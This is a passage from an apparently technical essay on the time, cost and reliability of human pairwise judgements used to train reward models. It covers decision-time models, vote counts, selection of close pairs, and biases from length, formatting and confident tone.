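The second formula follows from the first. When the judge stops, the evidence is $a$ with probability $p$ and $-a$ otherwise, so its average is $a(2p-1)$, or $a\tanh(av)$. Because evidence grows at an average rate of $v$, this average must also equal $v$ times the mean decision time. Dividing by $v$ gives the mean decision time.

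The table shows what happens as the perceived gap shrinks, first for a judge who keeps the barrier at 2 and then for one who raises it to stay 98% accurate. Time is in arbitrary units.

| Perceived gap $v$ | Time, barrier at 2 | Accuracy, barrier at 2 | Barrier needed for 98% accuracy | Time with that barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 98% | 2 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | 88% | 4 | 7.71 |
| 0.25 | 3.70 | 73% | 8 | 30.8 |
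| 0 | 4.00 | 50% | None is high enough | No limit |

With a fixed barrier, decision time roughly doubles as the outputs get closer in quality, then levels off because noise alone eventually carries the evidence to one barrier or the other. Meanwhile, accuracy falls toward chance. Decisions are slowest when the outputs are equally good and it makes no difference which one a person picks.

The time a judge needs to reach a given accuracy is proportional to $1/v^2$. After a time $t$, the gap has contributed $vt$ to the evidence, while the noise has a typical size of $\sqrt{t}$. The ratio of the two is $v\sqrt{t}$, so if the perceived gap is half as large, the judge needs four times as long to be equally sure.

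People probably behave more like the first judge than the second. Echenique and colleagues note that the model can describe someone who keeps learning about two options but faces a constant cost of waiting. A crowdworker who earns a fixed fee per pair has a high cost of waiting and good reason to set a low barrier. A judge who notices that the evidence isn't accumulating may also give up early, in which case close pairs might take no longer than others. As the gap shrinks, the developer would then get more wrong labels but see little change in judging time.

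Taking longer also doesn't help when the judge can't see the difference that matters. If the worse output looks better to the judge, a higher barrier only makes the judge choose it more consistently.

### How many people a developer has to ask

Voting obeys the same law. Suppose each judge independently picks the better output with probability $p$. After $n$ votes, the better output leads by $n(2p-1)$ on average, and the standard deviation of that lead is $2\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the average lead has to be about 1.64 standard deviations, which gives

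$$n \approx \frac{2.7\,p(1-p)}{\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

For small gaps, accuracy above chance is proportional to the gap, so the number of votes grows as one over the gap squared.

A developer can save votes by collecting them one at a time and stopping when one output leads by a set number. This is the drift-diffusion model again, with votes as the evidence and the required lead as the barrier. The last two columns of the table show the lead needed for at least 95% accuracy and the average number of votes needed to reach that lead.

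| Each judge's accuracy | Quality gap, in just noticeable differences | Votes, number fixed in advance | Lead needed to stop early | Average votes, stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.0 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 65 | 8 | 37 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 268 | 15 | 136 |

The fixed numbers are approximations. For judges who are 75% accurate, an exact calculation gives nine votes, because the majority of seven votes is right only 93% of the time.

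Stopping early saves up to half the votes, but halving the gap still roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The developer also doesn't know in advance how close a pair is. If the developer required a lead of 15 votes on every pair, a pair that 75% of judges get right would take about 30 votes. For two equal outputs, the same rule would require an average of 225 votes and then pick one at random. A cap on votes, after which the developer records a tie, would prevent the longest of these runs.

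The calculation assumes that judges make independent mistakes. If most of them share a mistake, such as favouring the longer output, more votes only make the wrong answer look more certain.

The law also applies to comparisons between whole models. The leaders on Arena were 3 points apart in September 2026. At that gap, about 36,000 direct votes between two models would give a 95% chance of putting the better-liked one ahead. At a 15-point gap, about 1,450 votes would be enough.

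Hardly anyone buys this many votes on a single pair. Projects more commonly collect one vote, or a few, and either accept the noise or discard the doubtful labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on judgements of "much better", because people had so often changed their minds about "slightly better". A project that discards half of its labels pays twice as much for each one it keeps.

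### How long comparisons take in practice

Comparisons are quick when there is nothing to read. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds on average to choose between two paintings, compared with 27.3 seconds to rate one directly. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports average times of about 10 seconds for rating how well a caption fitted an image, and reading even these short captions took up a significant part of that time.

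Comparing model outputs takes much longer. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had people compare two long answers from the same model to a deliberately difficult question about a document. Simply choosing between them took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, after the researchers removed outliers. Judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47.

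In the full version of the task, judges also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each. They marked about ten passages per pair, but the whole task took 455 seconds, just 9% more than the plain choice. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that judges have to read closely and work out their reasons anyway, so recording them adds little time. Judges therefore probably spent most of the seven minutes reading and thinking, though the times don't show how much they spent on each.

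A study of short stories gives a rough estimate of the split between reading and deciding. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of stories, each pair written from the same premise by two models. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, and each story was about 450 words long. At 250 words a minute, reading both would take 3.6 minutes, leaving 1.6 minutes for six choices, one about the stories overall and five about qualities such as empathy and authenticity. The readers' individual medians ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and the fastest would have had to read about 500 words a minute even if deciding took no time.

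The readers' votes were weak evidence of which story was better. Two readers preferred the same story overall only 51.9% of the time. If the pairs were equally close and every reader had the same chance of picking the more popular story, that chance would be about 60%, and the majority of seven readers would match the wider preference only 71% of the time. Each reader earned $100 for the 60 pairs, or $1.67 per pair, so seven votes cost about $12. Although each story fit on a page, matching the wider preference 95% of the time would require 65 votes, which would cost about $108 and take five and a half hours of reading.

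Some pairs were easier than others, and all seven readers agreed on at least one. Some of the disagreement seems to reflect taste, since individual readers gave consistent weight to different qualities. Small gaps in quality between the stories probably explain part of it too. An earlier study used the same criteria on stories that differed more in quality and found higher agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.72, compared with 0.07 here.

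Short comparison times can mean that people are skimming. The lawyers who compared graded legal work for Yang and colleagues took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, less than half the 4.7 minutes they needed to score one output against a list of criteria. Each lawyer compared three outputs in all three possible pairs, which saved some reading because they saw every output twice. But half of the pairs differed in length by about 600 words or more, and those extra words alone would take at least 2.4 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so many lawyers must have skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the speed may partly come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer output, which fits their estimate that length accounted for most of the lawyers' preference for the better work.

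Even these quick judgements were expensive. The study valued the time of lawyers at large firms at $1,000 an hour and other lawyers' time at $125, so the median comparison took $32 of a large-firm lawyer's time or $4 of another lawyer's.

Outputs can also get longer as models and tasks become more advanced, so they take more time to read regardless of how close they are in quality. By the end of the Llama 2 project, the average example was 84% longer, which would have increased reading time by the same percentage for a judge who read at a constant speed.

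### Experts comparing professional work

Comparisons take the most time when experts have to check a full day's work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a presentation or a legal document. Graders from the same occupation as the task's author read the request and any reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, at least one of them by a human expert, and wrote detailed reasons for their rankings.

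Each comparison took over an hour on average. The first time an expert graded a task, the grading took 109 minutes and cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation. The true cost was probably higher, since the experts were more experienced than the typical worker. The first grading presumably includes time to learn the task and its files, which the expert doesn't need to do again when comparing more outputs for the same task.

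The main results drew on 220 tasks. For each model, the researchers sampled three outputs per task and had three people grade each one, which comes to 1,980 comparisons. At an hour per comparison, testing a single model takes almost a working year of expert time.

Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from the human expert's. In a separate check, other experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human, and about 23% of their ratings favored the model's work. Three graders are enough to correct many mistakes when the work is clearly different, but not when it is close. If each expert is right 82% of the time, the majority of three is right 91% of the time, but if each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 65% of the time.

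Settling one such close pair with 95% confidence would take about 65 experts. At $86 each, that comes to about $5,600, more than 15 times the average cost of having an expert do the task from scratch ($361).

Review time also limits how much work a good model can save. GPT-5 produced its output about 90 times as fast as a human expert. But if an expert has to review each output and redo the task whenever the output falls short of human work, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. Even if every output were good enough, the process would be less than four times as fast, because the review takes 109 minutes and the task takes an average of 404.

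The time and repeated votes that human comparisons require give researchers a strong reason to use AI judges instead. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, about five points less often than the experts agreed with each other. It agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models, where reliable judging matters most. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study that uses GDPval tasks, relied on an AI judge that matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%.

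The next table multiplies these times by the number of votes needed for a majority to be right 95% of the time. The totals are only a rough guide because they use medians in place of averages.

| What people compare | One vote | 8 votes (each judge 75% accurate) | 65 votes (each judge 60% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paintings | 11 seconds | 1.4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Two legal documents | 1.9 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.1 hours |
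| Two 450-word stories | 5.2 minutes | 42 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| Two long answers about a document | 7.0 minutes | 56 minutes | 7.6 hours |
| Professional work in GDPval | Over 1 hour | Over 8 hours | Over 65 hours |

### Whether a small gap itself slows people down

None of these times show that people take longer because two outputs are close in quality. Professional reports take longer to compare than paintings because they contain more to read and check, and the studies also differ in their judges, pay and questions. To isolate the effect of the quality gap, a study would have to compare pairs that are close in quality with pairs that are far apart, keeping length and difficulty similar, but few datasets record the time.

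For simpler choices, it is well established that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) cite psychological experiments showing this in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. Their own experiments used images, and they warn that the time people need to take in the options, often treated as constant for images, may depend on the text in language tasks. If closer outputs also tend to be longer, slower judgements could be due entirely to reading time.

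The one direct attempt to infer preference strength from response times for language model outputs had little success. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, the public dataset in which Jha compared experts with crowdworkers, assuming that a faster choice meant a stronger preference. To allow for slow readers and long texts, they compared times only within the same judge and among texts of similar length. Response time still was not a useful sign of preference strength, although agreement between judges was. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this may be because MultiPref also asked judges to rate the strength of their preference, assess separate qualities and give reasons. The result doesn't rule out that close pairs slow people down, but it does mean that a developer can't tell how close two outputs are from response time alone.

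The drift-diffusion model suggests another reason to expect a weak signal. With a barrier of 2, reducing the perceived gap from 0.25 to zero lengthens the decision by only 8%, which differences in reading time could easily hide. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* likewise found, in tests on other kinds of choices, that response times help most when preferences are strong and add little when they are weak.

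High quality may not slow a comparison the way closeness does. Pirrone and colleagues' reanalysis of 40 datasets suggests that people choose faster when both options are attractive. If that holds for text, two excellent outputs should take no longer to compare than two mediocre ones of the same length and with the same gap in quality.

Echenique and colleagues point out that the standard datasets for training language models don't yet log response times, although recording them would take little effort. A good test would record reading time and deciding time separately, for example by showing the question only after the judge has finished reading. Judges would compare pairs of equal length, some close in quality and some far apart, and answer no other questions. If only reading takes longer as models improve, shorter outputs would recover much of the lost time. If people also deliberate longer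 over close pairs, shorter outputs would help less, and developers would do better to give judges a quick way to declare a tie.

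## How much a close comparison teaches

If 55% of judges prefer output A to output B, one more vote is very weak evidence of which output is better. Some methods for choosing training pairs still deliberately look for pairs this close. This can make sense, because a developer may want to know how large the difference is or what people value in general, and not only which output is better.

### Direction and size

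Suppose a developer starts with no idea which output is better, but knows that a judge picks the better one with probability $p$. The uncertainty that remains after one vote is the binary entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The vote therefore supplies $1-H(p)$ bits.

To learn the size of the Bradley-Terry score difference $d$, the relevant quantity is Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown number. If $d$ increases slightly, the log probability of a vote for the better output rises at the rate $1-p$, and that of a vote for the worse output falls at the rate $p$. The Fisher information is the variance of this rate:

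$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

| Votes for the better output | Score difference $d$ | Bits about which is better | Fisher information about $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.248 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.19 | 0.188 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.106 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.048 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.010 |

Votes on a close pair measure the size of the difference more precisely but leave more doubt about which output is better. With $n$ votes, the standard error of the estimated difference in log-odds is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that a voter prefers the first output. For a pair that splits 55 to 45, a hundred votes give a standard error of 0.2, which is as large as the difference itself. The developer learns that the outputs are close but may still have them in the wrong order. For a pair that splits 99 to 1, the same number of votes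 gives a standard error of 1.0. The order is clear, but the difference could plausibly be 3 or 6.

So there is no real conflict. How easily votes reveal the direction depends on how large $d$ is compared with its standard error, and for small differences

$$1-H(p) \approx \frac{d^2\,p(1-p)}{2\ln 2}$$

Near a tie, $p(1-p)$ is at its largest, so the votes measure the difference as precisely as votes can. But the difference itself is very small, so $d^2$ is tiny.

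### What a reward model learns from a pair

A reward model doesn't have to settle any particular pair. It has to learn what people value across many pairs, and Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, worked out how much a single comparison contributes to that. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the output, which in practice are the numbers in the network's last layer. If $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ are the two outputs' features, one comparison adds this much Fisher information about the weights:

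$$p(1-p)\,(\phi_A-\phi_B)(\phi_A-\phi_B)^\top$$

Two identical outputs have the highest possible $p(1-p)$, but comparing them teaches nothing because their features don't differ. With only one feature, the formula reduces to $x^2\,p(1-p)$, where $x$ is the difference in that feature. A larger $x$ gives the judge more to react to but also makes the choice more predictable. The product peaks at a score difference of 2.4, where 92% of judges agree, so by this measure the best pair for learning a single weight has a clear favorite.

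Two outputs can differ greatly on several features and still be nearly tied because their advantages cancel out. For example, if votes split evenly between a short proof and a more detailed one, the split shows how much detail people will give up for brevity. A reward model should therefore learn far more from close pairs that involve a trade-off than from two paraphrases of the same answer.

Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, using outputs from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One rule picked the pairs whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5, and another picked those with the widest predicted difference. The most successful rule, D-optimal design, maximizes the determinant of the summed information matrix, which favours a varied batch of uncertain pairs. A model trained on the pairs it chose learned to rank outputs with fewer labels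 than under the other rules, and the results were steadier. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment left out human judges' biases and the time they take.

Other tests of the idea have had mixed results. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that training reward models only on pairs with dissimilar outputs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) questions whether general criteria like D-optimality suit preference data, and reports better results with rules designed for such data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen for the policy's uncertainty and then for their reward margin, and found the random pairs hard to beat with equal labelling budgets. This may be because fresh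 samples from a strong policy are already useful, so a selection rule has less to improve.

### Questions the judge can answer

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples people label. It often chooses close pairs because it would learn little from an answer it can already predict. But a 50/50 prediction can mean either that the learner hasn't learned what people want or that people themselves can't decide.

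*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem using a household robot that is learning how fast to move. Suppose the user's favourite speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, and the user prefers whichever speed is nearer to it. Asking them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would halve the range if they answered correctly, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. Asking them to choose between 2 and 8 would also split the range at 5, and most users could answer easily.

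They also proved that a popular selection method, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, can fail completely. Two identical options are a best possible question by its criterion. Their alternative chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(\text{answer}\mid\omega)\big]$$

Here $\omega$ is the person's true preferences. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is what would remain if the robot knew those preferences, because the person might still be unsure which option to choose. Two identical options score $1-1=0$ bits. A question that divides the robot's hypotheses evenly and that the person can answer with certainty scores $1-0=1$ bit. If the person would answer correctly 55% of the time, the gain is $1-H(0.55)$, the same 0.007 bits as in the table.

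In a user study, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also saw the resulting behaviour and preferred what the robot had learned from those questions. So easier questions can also be more informative, at least for choices between short movements with a few features.

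Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's gain, for example for the time it takes to answer, and stop asking when every question's penalty exceeds its gain. A method that only seeks close pairs ignores this penalty. It also assumes that the learner can identify close pairs in advance and that people's choices follow the model without bias.

Bias distorts judges' choices most when two outputs are close in quality. Suppose judges favour longer outputs by 0.5 on the score scale, regardless of quality. If the shorter output is better by 3, judges still choose it 92% of the time. If it is better by 0.2, they choose the longer one 57% of the time. Votes on both pairs carry Fisher information, but on the close pair the reward model mostly learns about the bias.

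Accounting for decision time favours easier pairs, but only modestly unless judges respond to a close pair by checking it much more carefully. In the drift-diffusion model with a fixed barrier, a tied pair takes the longest to decide. It gives about 5.3 times as much Fisher information about $d$ per vote as a pair that 95% of judges get right. Per second of decision time, the ratio falls to 3.2, and adding the same reading time to both pairs moves it back towards 5.3. For learning the weight of one feature, the best pair has 92% agreement when information is measured per vote and 95% when it is measured per second of decision time.

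*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* tested an algorithm that favours close pairs. When the algorithm knew the true preferences and every question counted equally against its budget, it found the best option more reliably for moderately strong preferences than a method that ignored closeness. It did worse than that method in simulations based on three datasets of real choices and response times, where it had limited time and had to estimate the preferences itself. The simulations removed both advantages at once, but time had only a modest effect in the calculation above, so misjudging which pairs were close may have done more of the harm.

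### When a wrong choice is cheap

If two outputs are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one should hardly matter. Treat the score difference $d$ as the true quality gap. A judge picks the worse output with probability $1/(1+e^d)$ and loses $d$ when that happens, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{d}{1+e^{d}}$$

When two outputs differ by 0.2, judges are wrong 45% of the time, but their expected loss is only 0.09. The expected loss peaks at 0.28 when the difference is about 1.3, then falls to 0.15 at a difference of 2.9 because mistakes become rare.

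A vote on a close pair is also only slightly better than a coin toss, which would lose the developer $d/2$ on average. One vote reduces that expected loss by 0.01 when the difference $d$ is 0.2, and by 0.37 when it is 1.3. This argument implies that a developer should skip close pairs and give the judges other work.

The argument fails if the true gap is larger than the gap the judge perceives, so a pair that looks close is safe to ignore only if there is good reason to think the true gap is also small. Suppose one of two proofs contains a hidden error that makes it worse by 3, but the judge perceives a difference of only 0.2. The judge chooses the flawed proof 45% of the time, so the expected loss is 1.35, nearly five times the maximum in the calculation above.

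Small losses also add up when progress consists of many small steps. Suppose a developer considers 100 changes to a model, one after another, and each is equally likely to improve its outputs by 0.2 points or worsen them by 0.2 points. A developer who always recognised the improvements would adopt about 50 changes and gain 10 points in total. One who relied on a single vote to judge each change would gain only 1 point, a tenth as much, because they would adopt nearly as many harmful changes as useful ones.

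Developers can learn a lot from close comparisons by pooling votes, even when they would learn almost nothing from each comparison alone. If a change makes thousands of answers slightly clearer, judges don't need to get any one pair right for the overall preference to show, provided that their errors don't all lean in the same direction.

### Training without close pairs

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested what happens when developers discard close pairs. They trained an initial reward model on Anthropic's public comparison data and used it to score both outputs in every pair. They kept the pairs whose two scores differed most, trained a new reward model on them, and used that model to train a policy. GPT-4 judged how often the policy's outputs beat the outputs that people had chosen in the original data.

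| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the largest differences | Share of pairs the filter kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The filter raised the win rate by 5 to 11 percentage points over training on all the pairs. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and reported the best result for each method. For Mistral, even the best random subset beat the full dataset by more than 4 points, which suggests a good deal of luck. But the filter also beat the best random subset in all four cases.

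Filtering made the reward models more confident but not noticeably more accurate at picking the preferred output in test pairs. It raised their "calibrated accuracy", the probability they assigned to people's choices. Perhaps the wider spread of scores gave the policy a clearer signal during training.

Many of the discarded labels may also have been wrong. GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original labels on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest score differences, but on fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. Lin and colleagues argue that the usual loss treats every label as certain, even when only 55% of people would have made the same choice. With enough pairs, this should add noise rather than a systematic error, because the other 45% of labels would favor the other output, so the argument supports filtering a small dataset more than a very large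 one.

Performance generally fell when the filter went further and kept only the easiest pairs, less than 50 or 60% of the data. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the reward model learning a simplified version of what people prefer.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found something similar when they sorted pairs by how often people had actually agreed. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the pairs in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization data that had more than one judgement. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had the pairs with the lowest, one had a spread of agreement like that in the original data, and one was a random sample.

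The reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on test pairs, and the one trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. One of the low-agreement pairs had split 11 to 11. Both summaries asked, in slightly different words, whether the writer should visit childhood places on a road trip or go somewhere new, so a reward model could learn little from comparing them.

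They also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
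| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Pairs on which everyone agreed taught the model to recognise factual consistency, but a set with mixed levels of agreement did more for coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a dataset of only easy comparisons risks teaching superficial features. They note that the random set was similar to the mixed one, yet the models trained on them had correlations with factual consistency of 0.69 and 0.35. Such a large difference suggests that chance strongly influenced the results, so the details are less certain than the overall pattern.

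A moderate number of close pairs should do limited harm to a reward model. Shen, Sharma and Qin reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the damage, because guessing is already 50% accurate. A model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. Still, if a third of the pairs in a dataset were close enough for judges to be wrong 45% of the time, only 15% of all labels would be wrong as a result, half the share reversed in the experiment.

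### When hard pairs help

Two more recent studies found uses for hard pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept only the hardest 10% of pairs from four datasets. To measure difficulty, they scored each output by how much more probable it was under a DPO-trained model than under the reference model, as in the DPO loss. They then subtracted the rejected output's score from the chosen output's and kept the pairs with the smallest results.

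Policies trained with DPO on this tenth of the data did about as well as, or better than, those trained on all of it. Their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 17.9 to 20.6%, compared with 17.8 to 18.7% for policies trained on the full datasets. They beat policies trained on a random tenth by about one percentage point on all four datasets. Reward models trained on the hard pairs also beat those trained on random pairs, but did slightly worse than those trained on the full data on three of the four datasets.

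However, these pairs may not have been close. The selection used the signed gap, so the pairs ranked hardest were those where the model most strongly preferred the output labeled as worse. If the model disagreed with more than a tenth of the labels, it disagreed with the label on every selected pair. Such a pair can be easy for a person, for example if one output contains an obvious factual error that the model missed. People labeled only one of the four datasets, so the results are also weak evidence of what human judges would find hard.

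In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted a pair of outputs as harder the closer their ratings from AI judges were. When they used DPO to train LLaMA-3-8B on 5,000 pairs at a time, pairs with small gaps in ratings gave worse results than pairs with large ones. They then used DPO on only the easier pairs and afterward trained the model to imitate the chosen outputs from the 7,387 hardest. This raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 14%, from 9% with ordinary DPO, but the same model did worse on Arena-Hard, which also uses an AI judge. When they used imitation for about 18,700 pairs, the AlpacaEval rate fell to 6%, and with 30,700 it fell to 4%.

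Imitation doesn't use the rejected output, so this benefit did not come from the comparison. If both outputs are good, either is a reasonable example to copy, so the judge's choice hardly matters. A developer could get much the same benefit by asking only whether an output is good enough to imitate.

The results conflict less when pairs that are hard for judges are separated from pairs that are hard for a model. Pairs that divided the judges taught reward models little in the summarization study, but pairs that a model gets wrong can be valuable if the labels are reliable. This fits the information-gain formula, which favours questions that the learner can't predict but people can answer. The distinction doesn't explain everything, since Qi and colleagues also report competitive results on Anthropic's data, where Lin and colleagues got the best results by removing pairs with small gaps. The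 difference could come from how they measure difficulty. Lin and colleagues use an unsigned gap, which removes pairs on which a model is undecided, while Qi and colleagues use a signed gap, which selects pairs on which the model confidently disagrees with the label.

A developer therefore makes the best use of judges' time by showing them pairs that the reward model is unsure or wrong about but people are not. These pairs are hard to find in advance, because nobody knows whether judges will agree until at least two have compared the same pair. They may also become rarer as the policy improves, because more of the pairs that the reward model can't rank will be ones that people can't rank either.

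## Superficial cues in choices between similar outputs

A judge who has to choose between two outputs of nearly equal quality may pick the longer or more confident one, even if it is no better. A feature that sways choices in this way is a superficial cue. Adding one term to the Bradley-Terry model describes its effect:

$$P(\text{better output preferred}) = \sigma(d+c)$$

Here $d$ is the score difference due to quality, and $c$ is the effect of the cue. $c$ is positive when the cue favours the better output and negative when it favours the worse one. The table shows how often judges choose the better output when $c$ has magnitude 0.8.

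| Gap $d$ | No cue | Cue favours the better output | Cue favours the worse output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 73% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 83% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 94% | 77% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 90% |

The cue makes little difference when the quality gap is 3, but most judges choose the worse output whenever the cue favoring it is larger than the gap.

More votes on such a pair make the result worse, because the cue pushes every judge the same way. At a gap of 0.2, one judge is right 35% of the time, a majority of seven judges 21%, and a majority of a hundred about 0.1%. A study can cancel a cue only if it can assign the cue at random. For example, it can show each output on the left to half of the judges, but it can't easily swap the outputs' lengths.

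Even if a superficial cue's influence stays constant, it decides more choices as outputs get closer in quality. Suppose the differences in quality score between pairs of a model's outputs follow a bell curve centered on zero. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a cue equivalent to 0.8 points outweighs the quality gap in 31% of pairs. That share rises to 58% when the standard deviation is 1, and to 89% when it is 0.5.

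### Length, formatting and wording

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length most directly, by reversing which of two legal documents was longer. In the cue model, the lawyers' choices correspond to a quality gap of 0.30 and a length cue of 0.56, though part of that cue may be useful content. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that when users compared outputs during ordinary conversations, an output 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw rates also reflect any tendency of better models to write more.

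People don't always prefer longer outputs. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen and rejected outputs had nearly the same average length, at 956 and 940 characters. The preference for longer outputs also varies by language. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, found it strongest among people judging Hindi outputs, who preferred the longer one in 85.6% of relevance comparisons.

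*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the largest recent analysis of formatting. It uses about 137,000 French-language votes that had a winner, taken from Compar:IA, a public comparison site run by the French government. It estimates how much the odds of winning rise when an output has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, after accounting for which models wrote the two outputs.

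| Feature | Formatting feature alone | With other formatting features | With length and wording as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because long outputs also tend to contain more bold text, headers and lists, and a regression can't cleanly separate the effects of features that occur together. Each effect is small. Raising the odds by 11% increases an output's chance of winning in an evenly matched pair from 50% to 52.6%, which corresponds to a cue of about 0.1. But an output one standard deviation ahead on all of the first five features would win about 57% of the time.

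Nearly all models now write grammatical text, so fluency in that sense hardly separates them. The closest measure to fluency in the French data is vocabulary variety, the share of different words in each stretch of 50. It has the largest estimate in the last column and is almost unrelated to length. It may partly reflect substance, since a specific, technical answer uses more distinct words than a vague one. Standard readability measures made little difference.

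### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to write some outputs assertively, as if they knew the topic very well, and others cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. The table shows how many outputs the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

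| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive outputs were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. Crowdworkers marked errors in about a tenth as many assertive outputs as the researchers did, but in more than half as many cautious ones. The cautious outputs may really have contained fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

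The researchers' own rates are rough. The experiment had five versions of each task (two varied the complexity of the language), so 300 checks cover about 60 outputs per version, with a margin of error of around ten points. That sample is too small to establish that assertive outputs contained more errors than cautious ones, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be due to chance. The task also gave crowdworkers little reason to be thorough. The instructions asked them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but judging by the pay rates, they typically spent less than three minutes on two outputs.

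Assertive outputs also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Part of this correlation may arise because people who like an output tend to think well of all its features, and so rate it as more assertive. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to the wrong question, the crowdworkers marked it as less factual too, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

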